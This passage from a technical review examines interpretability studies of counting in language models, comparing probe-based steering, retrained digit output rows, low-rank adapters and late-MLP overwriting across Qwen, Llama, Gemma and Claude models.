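The edit didn't steer the count. Gemma gave the same answer every time. Upward edits changed Qwen's answer seven times at layers 19 and 21, but six of them lowered it from 3 to 2 and only one raised it from 3 to 4. Downward edits changed one answer, from 3 to 2. Random directions also lowered some answers, while an edit of zero strength changed nothing. The test used only ten passages per model, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

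This tests a ridge direction at an item position, but other results from the same paper suggest that the position was a poor choice. Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text and then restored the original states at their positions. Restoring the full records in the first layer reduced the error by about half of the true count, while restoring only the state at the end of each record changed it by less than 1.5% of the true count at any layer. So the end-of-record state, where they fitted the probe, had almost no influence on the answer by itself, although a ridge probe there predicts the running count with an $R^2$ of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma.

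Editing one record may also be too little, because the attention heads that collect the records spread their attention over most of them, with an effective coverage of about 80%. The last record therefore supplies only part of what reaches the answer position. The direction came from passages with ten records, which neither model counted correctly in the test set, so it may not suit passages with three.

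With reasoning on, the models write out the records one by one, and the relevant positions shift to this list. Zeroing the states of the records in the passage left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the states of the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

Shan and colleagues steered this process by replacing whole states. In lists without numbering, they replaced the state of item $k-1$ with that of item $k$. Qwen then skipped a record and wrote record $k+1$ next in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. When they put the item's own state back instead, this happened in no trials for Qwen and two for Gemma. But the transplanted state also contains information about a particular city, as they acknowledge. The model could look for the next record after that city without keeping a count.

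### Steering counts in images

Vision-language models have no obvious equivalent of an item position, because the image encoder shares information among all parts of an image before the language model begins. With CountScope, Hasani and colleagues found that the empty background often carries more information about the count than the objects do. On their largest grid, background patches gave the correct number an average probability of 0.61, and object patches 0.42.

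El-Shangiti and colleagues instead steered at the last prompt token, using the classifier-based edit described earlier. They ran this experiment only on InternVL2-1B, the smallest of their four models, and applied the edit at the layer where the classifier was most accurate.

On images whose objects varied in both colour and shape, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. On the two sets with a single shape, it rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Random directions left accuracy near the baseline at low strengths and reduced it at high ones. Strong edits along the classifier's directions could also reduce accuracy, which fell below the baseline at a strength of around 45 on images with one colour and several shapes.

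That drop raises a question about the method. If $y$ is the true count, $\hat y$ the model's answer and $w_c$ the classifier's weight vector for count $c$, the steering direction is

$$\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y} \rVert}$$

When the model is right, $y = \hat y$ and the formula gives 0/0, which doesn't define a steering direction. If El-Shangiti and colleagues had left those images alone, steering could only have turned wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy could not have fallen below the baseline. It did fall, so their software must have changed some correct answers in a way the formula doesn't describe.

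This also affects the comparison with random directions, which can break correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. A fairer control would apply random edits only to the images that the real edit changes. Steering towards a chosen wrong count would also help. If the model then printed that count, that would show that the answer follows the direction, and the researcher wouldn't need to know the correct answer.

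The result doesn't apply directly to ridge probes, because in these models a single regression direction predicted the count poorly, especially in later layers. The classifier with nine vectors did much better.

### Counting characters to break lines

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a count that a model uses but doesn't output. In text with a fixed line width, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku learns to predict a newline wherever the next word wouldn't fit. To do this, it has to track the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the width of earlier lines.

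A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Line widths in the experiment ranged from 15 to 150 characters, which suggests a typical error of roughly four characters. The average states for the different counts form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance among them.

A simple helix shows why a probe can do well on such a curve and still give a poor edit. Suppose the state for a count of $n$ is

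$$\left(n,\; \cos\frac{2\pi n}{40},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{40}\right)$$

A linear probe can read $n$ from the first coordinate without using the other two. Clamping the probe from 42 to 52 changes the first coordinate but leaves the angle at 18 degrees, whereas a real count of 52 has an angle of 108 degrees. A later layer that reads the angle would be unaffected by the edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that work in a similar way. They rotate the curve for the character count to align it with the curve for the line width, and respond strongly when the two counts differ by a certain amount.

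Gurnee and colleagues therefore moved the state along the curve. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they subtracted the average state for the current count and added the average state for another count $c$. They made this edit at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, giving the second-to-last token a count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing $c$ changed whether the model broke the line. The edit still had this effect when restricted to the six directions.

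They removed the six-dimensional count subspace and, as a control, a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. This is good evidence that line breaking depends on the subspace, but the control applies only to removal, and the substitution used a single prompt. They also didn't compare the substitution with an edit along the probe direction, so the helix is only a possible reason for such an edit to fail.

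The experiment has one advantage over tests in which the model prints a number. An edit can't succeed just by overlapping with the output row for a digit, because the answer is a newline and the edited layers are early ones, far from the output.

The choice of which quantity to probe mattered too. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without a map of the model's features and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

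### Position, depth, dimension and direction

The table compares these edits with the earlier clamp at the answer position.

| Experiment | Where | What the edit changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Fan, clamp | answer position, four depths | one ridge direction | almost none |
| Dai and Fan, shift | many items, middle layers | 8 to 32 directions | slope of 0.20 to 0.52 in three of six models |
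| Dai and Fan, transplant | last 8 to 12 items, from layer 5 or 8 upwards | whole states | exact in 26 of 51 cases |
| Hasani and colleagues, patch | two or three items and their commas | whole states | expected answer usually likeliest if the question came first |
| Shan and colleagues, steering | last record, every layer in turn | one ridge direction | no reliable control |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues, steering | last prompt token, one layer | a different direction for each pair of counts | up to 19 points more accurate |
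| Gurnee and colleagues, substitution | last two tokens, three early layers | six directions | changed line breaks |

Most of these experiments differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. Dai and Fan's controls are better evidence about position and depth. At layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b, the same edit had a slope of 0.43 when applied across the items and −0.01 when applied at the answer position. It had almost no effect when applied across the items in the first edited layer. So position and depth both matter in this model, although editing across the items also changed many more tokens than editing at the answer position.

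The evidence on dimension is easy to misread, because every edit to a single state adds one vector to it, however many directions the researcher used to construct that vector. The edits differ in whether the vector's direction depends on the starting count and the target. The two ridge edits always used the same direction and changed only the distance. The class-specific edits in images and the substitution for line breaks used a different vector for each pair of counts, which lets an edit follow a curve.

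But these vectors also came from averages or classifiers instead of a ridge regression, so their success could be due to either difference. None of these experiments applied a single ridge direction across all the items at a layer where a broader edit worked. Layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b would be a good place to try it. A researcher could clamp the running count along the ridge direction at every item, then repeat the test with the average step per item and with the difference between the two specific counts. If only the difference between the two counts worked, the curve would explain why the other two failed. If only the ridge clamp failed, the problem would be the probe's weights.

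## Why a readable count does not reach the answer

Suppose a model prints "6" for a list of seven items, even though a probe at the answer position returns 7. The counting literature offers two main explanations. Either the output matrix can't convert the direction that encodes the count into the right token, or a late block replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Both assume that the model would otherwise use the readable count, but the answer could also come from a different, less accurate tally.

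### How to tell the explanations apart

Whether the model prefers "7" to "6" depends on the difference between their scores. Since each block adds its output to the initial vector $h_0$, this margin splits into one contribution per block:

$$z_7 - z_6 \;\propto\; (u_7 - u_6)\cdot\Big(h_0 + \sum_\ell (a_\ell + m_\ell)\Big)$$

The rows here include the weights of the final normalisation. Apart from these weights, the normalisation only rescales the total. A researcher could follow the margin through the layers for many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the list has six or seven items.

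| Explanation | Effect of the seventh item on the margin |
|---|---|
| Misaligned output | none in the final state |
| Noisy readout | raises it on average, but wording and topic change it more |
| Late overwriting | makes it positive until a late block turns it negative |

To test whether the model uses the readable count, the researcher would also have to change that count in the activations and check whether the margin changes with it. No published study seems to have done all of this on one set of prompts. The existing evidence comes from separate measurements of angles, repairs and ablations, mostly in different models.

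### The angle between probes and digit rows

Garcia makes the most detailed case that count directions are misaligned with the output rows for number tokens. He fitted a ridge probe at every layer of Qwen3-8B and computed the absolute cosine between its weights and those rows. The cosine averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. A positive-control probe, fitted to the token that the model was about to print, had a cosine of 0.115. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in directions that the digit rows can't read out.

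Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reach the same conclusion for single-digit counts in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*. They report that the digit rows are orthogonal to a whole count subspace. If that subspace contained the count-mean directions, this would be a stronger result than a small cosine with one probe direction.

Added items can change the digit scores even when the cosine with a ridge probe is small, because an added item moves the average state along the count-mean direction, not along the probe's noise-cancelling weights. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the probe $(1,-1)$ is perfect, suppose the output matrix prints the digit nearest to the sum of the coordinates, $c + 2n$. The direction that gives this sum has a cosine of 0 with the probe, but each added item still raises the sum by one on average. If the noise $n$ has a standard deviation of 1, the sum rounds to the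 right digit only about 20% of the time. This model has a perfect probe, a cosine of zero and poor accuracy, as in Garcia's results. Its digit scores follow the count on average, but its answers are often wrong because the scores also follow the noise.

Garcia tried three other kinds of direction in layers 31 to 35. Linear discriminant analysis, another noise-cancelling method, gave a cosine of 0.016, close to the ridge probe's 0.011 in those layers. The mean-difference direction gave 0.038 and the principal-component direction 0.040. He describes all four directions as near or below the random level, but the mean-difference and principal-component values are about three times that level. We would expect this pattern if the digit rows respond weakly to added items and the ridge weights obscure this response. Both values are still only a third of the positive control, but that control is itself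 a probe, so they aren't directly comparable with it.

The digit scores give more direct evidence. In the logit-lens test on 500 prompts, the correct number scored highest among the number tokens 38.6% of the time at the last layer. The six counts were equally common, so scores that didn't depend on the count would be right about a sixth of the time. Accuracy reaches about 73% on prompts with one to three items and never exceeds about 10% on prompts with twelve. The output matrix therefore responds to the count on this benchmark, mainly when the count is small. The response may be much weaker on Garcia's other set, with counts from 1 to 9, where the unmodified model picks the right digit only 13.7% of the time, close to the 11% expected by chance.

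### Cosines and accuracy

If misalignment caused the errors, accuracy should rise and fall with the cosine, but within counting it does not. On natural-language counting prompts, the cosine is 0.015, no higher than on the synthetic ones, yet the unmodified model is right 88.7% of the time. Garcia's best evidence for a link comes from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where the model is right about 70% of the time and the cosines with the rows for A, B, C and D are 0.31 to 0.48.

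Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Garcia suggests that digit rows are insensitive to the count because digits in training text mostly appear in dates, ordinals and numbered lists, and training pulls each row towards the average state that precedes its token. To test this, he retrained the nine digit rows. Retraining on arithmetic prompts left the cosine at about 0.01 and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%. Retraining on counting prompts raised the cosine to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%. This fits his explanation, but rows that more than double the accuracy still fall within the range he calls orthogonal.

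Part of the problem is that the cosine with a single row is the wrong quantity. Suppose the state contains a count coordinate $x$ and a constant, and the digit scores are

$$z_k = kx - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-k)^2}{2}$$

The digit nearest $x$ always gets the highest score, so this readout is perfect. Subtracting the same vector from every row doesn't change the ranking, so the components along $x$ could also run from −4 for "1" to +4 for "9". The row for "5" would then be perpendicular to the count direction. The ranking depends on how the component changes from one digit to the next.

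In Qwen3-8B, the digit rows are similar, with an average cosine of 0.735. If two rows have that cosine and equal length, their difference is about 0.73 times as long as either one. A probe direction with cosines of +0.032 and −0.032 with the two rows would have a cosine of 0.088 with their difference. Garcia reports absolute values, which hide the signs, so the preference between two digits could depend on the probe direction more than 0.032 suggests.

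The cosine of 0.006 in Qwen3-14B is weak evidence for his further claim that the misalignment gets worse with scale. It is about half the random average for that model, but a random direction has a cosine that small or smaller with any given row about a third of the time. When a cosine is already near the random average, reducing it further makes little difference to the output.

### Retraining the digit rows

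If the digit rows read the wrong directions, replacing them should restore the count. Garcia replaced the nine rows for "1" to "9" (36,864 parameters) and compared this with low-rank training of the attention weights. The table shows accuracy on entity counting in Qwen3-8B.

| Intervention | Next token, digits only | Next token, any token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
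| Nine new digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Low-rank training of attention | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% ± 7.2% |

For the middle column, he also trained the new rows to beat the non-digit tokens. When the choice was restricted to digits, new rows also raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% for character counting and from 57.7% to 99.2% for list length.

These gains can't show that misalignment is the cause, because fitting nine new rows is nearly the same as fitting a nine-class probe and using it as the model's output. Fitting new rows works whenever the count is linearly readable from the final state. It would recover the count even if a late MLP had overwritten the answer but left the count readable elsewhere in the state, or if the model had never used the count. The same limit applies to the result from Sunnam and colleagues, who used a probe to design a low-rank correction to the output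 matrix and report that it restored accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

For entity counting, the new rows do much worse on middle counts than on small or large ones:

| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with new rows | 92% | 100% | 80% | 51% | 40% | 37% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

Garcia attributes the low scores to competition from spaces, newlines and other common tokens. Yet these accuracies come from a choice among digits only, where a newline can't win. The fitting method offers a better explanation. He appears to have used ridge regression for the new rows in this test. Suppose we fit each digit's score to be 1 for its own count and 0 for the others, and three counts lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line. The best straight-line scores are

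$$\frac13 - \frac{x}{2}, \qquad \frac13, \qquad \frac13 + \frac{x}{2}$$

The middle digit never scores higher than both of its neighbours, even though the count is perfectly readable. Real states have many more directions, so the effect would be milder, but it would still lower the scores of the middle counts.

In a repeat of the experiment, fitting the rows by gradient descent raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5%, and adding 50 more rows didn't help. Garcia thinks the task itself causes the remaining gap. But his logistic classifier, which also has one weight vector per digit, answered every test prompt correctly at the last layer. Unless those prompts were much easier, the gap comes from how he fitted the rows.

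In one free-generation test with an eight-token limit, the unmodified model printed a digit in 99.7% of cases and was correct in 25.5%. With the new digit rows, it never printed a digit. Only these rows differed between the two runs, so they must have lowered the digits' scores at the positions where the model would normally have printed one. A ridge fit to targets of 0 and 1 would do this, because its scores would be far too small to beat those of ordinary tokens. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, the model with the new rows was correct in 59.2% of cases.

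In these experiments, the model therefore has to start printing a number and also choose the right one. Multiplying the original digit rows by two or three solved only the first problem. Accuracy with all tokens allowed rose from 0% to 26.5%, almost the same as the 26.8% with only digits allowed. Part of the apparent counting failure is that the model isn't about to print a digit at that position.

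In free generation on entity counting, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scores 0.1%, 7.2%, 25.5% or 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and the token limit. Garcia warns against comparing numbers across these protocols. The work is also a single-author preprint, so the exact size of any repair is less certain than the broad finding that new weights can extract the count.

### Low-rank training in earlier layers

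The repair that survives free generation leaves the output matrix alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only those:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Garcia used rank 16, so $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns. He trained 7.67 million parameters in the query weights, which help determine where each position attends, and the value weights, which determine what information attention passes on. Five runs on a mix of entity counting, character counting and addition gave accuracies between 71.5% and 89.0%, averaging 83.1%. Three runs on entity counting alone gave accuracies between 94.5% and 97.0%.

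The original digit rows can thus produce correct counts once earlier layers supply a suitable state. This is consistent with *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, in which Basri and Jacobs prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a model's top few tokens. A digit row doesn't have to point along the count direction if the last layers can convert the count into a state that aligns with the row. Training can correct the misalignment between the state and the rows by changing either one.

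Garcia trained adapters in different parts of the network to locate the fault. He also used the logit lens at the last layer to find the rank of the correct digit among all 152,000 tokens.

| Trained weights | Accuracy in free generation | Rank of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 67.0% | 14 |
| Key | 49.5% | 1 |
| Value | 68.0% | 229 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLP | 96.0% | 3,384 |
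| Query and value | 63.5% | 9 |

He takes the low rank for query and value weights as evidence that they repair the original fault, and attributes the MLP result to a general gain in capacity. The table doesn't support this. Training the key weights gives a better rank and the worst accuracy, while training the MLPs gives the worst rank and the best accuracy. If accuracy after training showed where the fault was, it would most likely be in the MLPs.

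In the MLP result, the digit ranks 3,384th at the last prompt token, so it can't be the next token. The model must print something else first, perhaps a space, and then the digit. The rank at the last prompt token is therefore weak evidence of how the model produces its answer. More generally, training can settle on any change that lowers the error. New MLP weights could convert the existing count into token scores, cancel a wrong answer or work out the count again, and the final accuracy would be the same.

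The numbers in this comparison are also uncertain. They come from one random seed, and the 63.5% for query and value weights is far below the 94.5 to 97.0% in the main entity-counting runs. Garcia gives 0.13 million parameters for the query-only variant, which matches one layer rather than all 36, so these adapters may have been much smaller.

### Late overwriting

In the rival explanation, a late block replaces a correct answer. Venkatesh looked for such a block in three small models that miscount repeated words. For each layer, he applied the logit lens before the attention block, after it, and after the MLP, and noted which number scored highest. In Llama-3.2-1B with ten repetitions of "apple", the top number is 12 before layer 14 and after its attention block, but 8 after its MLP, and the model then prints "8". In all three models, the final wrong number appears between 85% and 93% of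 the way through the network.

Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites the correct count. For Llama-3.2-1B, this description doesn't fit the measurements. The top number before layer 14 is 12 whether the list has 7, 10 or 15 items, so the MLP usually replaces one wrong number with another. Nor does it erase the readable count, since a probe at that layer still has an $R^2$ of 0.997. (Here too, the probe may only be reading prompt length.)

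In Llama-3.2-3B, the number entering layer 26 is correct for ten items, but the layer's MLP changes it from 10 to 14. For eleven and twelve items, the number is already wrong when it enters the layer, where it is still 10. For seven items, the same MLP corrects a 6 to a 7.

Removing the suspected MLP tests whether it causes the errors. Venkatesh set its output to zero in both models. In the larger one, he also replaced its output with the average from prompts that list ten different words.

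| Items | 1B, unmodified | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the MLP corrects none of the wrong answers and makes the only right answer wrong. In the 3B model, replacing the MLP's output with an average brings every answer to within one of the true count, whereas the unmodified model always answers 14 for ten or more items. This is fairly good evidence that layer 26 prevents a roughly correct count from reaching the output. However, the average comes from prompts that this model answers with "11", which could explain some of the answers near 11.

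The format of the list also changes what this MLP does. When commas, newlines or vertical bars separate the words, Llama-3.2-3B counts ten items correctly, and layer 26 favours the correct number over 14. Llama-3.2-1B fails with all of these separators. Venkatesh reports conflicting results for the third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which counts correctly with commas in one table but not in an appendix. Most of the layer-by-layer analysis uses a single prompt per condition, so these are case studies of particular errors.

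### Suppression in letter counting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a similar claim about counting letters. They asked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word, where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

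Letter counts are harder to read at the answer position than word counts are. In Qwen2.5-3B, linear classifiers recovered the letter count in more than 80% of cases at the last token of the word, but in fewer than 80% at the last token of the prompt. Some of the error may therefore arise before any late block acts, because the count doesn't fully reach the position where the model answers.

For prompts the models answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the printed answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention block by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

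The gap between the wrong and correct digits' probabilities can widen without the correct digit being suppressed. Suppose a middle layer gives the wrong digit, "1", a probability of 2% and the correct digit, "2", a probability of 1%, because most of the probability is still on words. If the final layer gives them 60% and 30%, the gap has grown from 1 to 30 points, although "1" was twice as probable as "2" in both layers. The gap is always positive at the end because only wrongly answered prompts were selected, and it is usually small before the late layers because the lens puts little probability on digits there. Showing that a block overwrites the correct answer would require prompts where the correct digit led before that block.

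The patching evidence is also limited. Restoring one attention head's activation from a prompt with the intended answer made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to give that answer, by 10 to 15% of the normal effect. Datta and colleagues say this head is in the final layer, but they label it layer 32 in a model with 36 layers. They didn't test whether removing the suspected blocks repairs the count.

### Weakening late MLPs

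Bai and Mehrotra tested this in two models with about 30 billion parameters. Suppressing parts of the late MLPs raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without hurting performance on low counts, so it did not simply trade one set of errors for another. They also found that large counts crowd together, so the MLPs may not be the only cause of errors on high counts.

Ait Hou and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off on the lists of 11, 13 and 15 words that they had also tried to correct by steering. In two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 27B, the logit lens shows the correct second digit ahead of the wrong one in the middle layers but behind it near the end. The letter-counting evidence did not show this change. The team then multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its contribution and halves its size.

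The best layer corrected six of eight near misses in Qwen2.5-32B. That rate is inflated, because Ait Hou and colleagues chose the layer on the same eight examples. They therefore split all the errors at these lengths randomly into halves, chose the layer on one half and measured its success on the other. They repeated this 20 times for each model.

| Model | Errors tested | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
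| Qwen2.5-32B | 102 | 0.20 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 103 | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 0.055 ± 0.022 |

Gemma makes the same kind of error and shows the same late switch in the logit lens, yet this edit hardly helps. The switch therefore doesn't show that a single MLP causes the error. Several blocks may each contribute, or attention may cause it. Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict which models the edit would work on, based on how concentrated each model's wrong answers are. Their rule predicted almost no effect for Mistral-Small-24B, but the edit corrected 28% of its errors.

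In a wider test of Qwen2.5-32B that included prompts the model had answered correctly, the edit corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 correct answers wrong. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the rest of the network scores the true number 1 unit higher, and a late MLP always raises the score of 12 relative to 11 by 3 units. The table gives the margin by which the true number leads.

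| | 11 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| MLP removed | 1 | 1 |
| MLP multiplied by −0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The first margin is realistic. On 11-item lists, after printing the first "1", Qwen2.5-32B gives the wrong digit, "2", a probability of 0.885 and the correct digit, "1", a probability of 0.111, which is a lead of about 2.1 logits for the wrong digit. Reversing the MLP makes the answers correct for 11-item lists but wrong for 12-item lists.

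Removing the MLP would be the better repair in this example, but results from the real model are more mixed. When Ait Hou and colleagues varied the strength of one late MLP, accuracy ranged from 75.5% on even counts and 65.3% on odd counts to 86.5% on even and 58.1% on odd. In their full results, the unmodified model scored about 84% on even and 59% on odd. The first pair of scores therefore probably comes from weakening the MLP, which would mean the MLP helps on even lists about as much as it hurts on odd ones. It seems to add a preference for even numbers, and without it the model still miscounts many lists.

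### Which explanations can hold together

Complete misalignment and late overwriting cannot both occur on the same prompt unless the correct answer reaches the token scores by a separate route. If the digit scores never respond to the count, a late block has no correct answer to replace. A weak or noisy response, however, makes overwriting easier. When the true number leads its neighbour by only a small margin, even a modest bias toward another number is enough to change the answer. Crowding would shrink that margin further at high counts.

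| Task and models | Best-supported explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entity counting, Qwen3-8B (Garcia) | weak or noisy readout | repairs would also work under other explanations |
| Repeated words, Llama-3.2-3B (Venkatesh) | late MLP blocks a roughly correct count | very few prompts |
| Repeated words, Llama-3.2-1B (Venkatesh) | unclear | removing the MLP corrects nothing |
| Word lists, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B (Ait Hou and colleagues) | late preference for certain numbers | the edit corrects a quarter of errors at most |
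| Word lists, Gemma 2 27B (Ait Hou and colleagues) | late switch of unknown origin | reversing single MLPs hardly helps |
| Letters, Qwen2.5-3B (Datta and colleagues) | partial loss before the answer position, perhaps with late suppression | no repair tested |
| High counts, two 30B models (Bai and Mehrotra) | late MLPs together with crowding | best-case improvement |

Larger models also show preferences for certain numbers. Dai and Fan found that when frontier models miscount long rows, their wrong answers are favoured round numbers, whatever the true count. In the Qwen models, the preference for even numbers is present before instruction tuning and stronger after it. On common-word lists, the gap between even and odd lengths rises from 47 to 77 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 22 to 53 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

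None of this shows that the count a probe reads is the one that would reach the answer if the late layers behaved differently. Even in Llama-3.2-3B, the roughly correct count that reaches the answer when the MLP is averaged may come from a different tally than the one the probe reads. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B count almost perfectly when they have to list the items before answering. They take this as a sign that the models can count but go wrong in how they give the answer. But a written list gives the model new text to count from, so success with a list doesn't show whether a correct count was available when the model had to answer at once.
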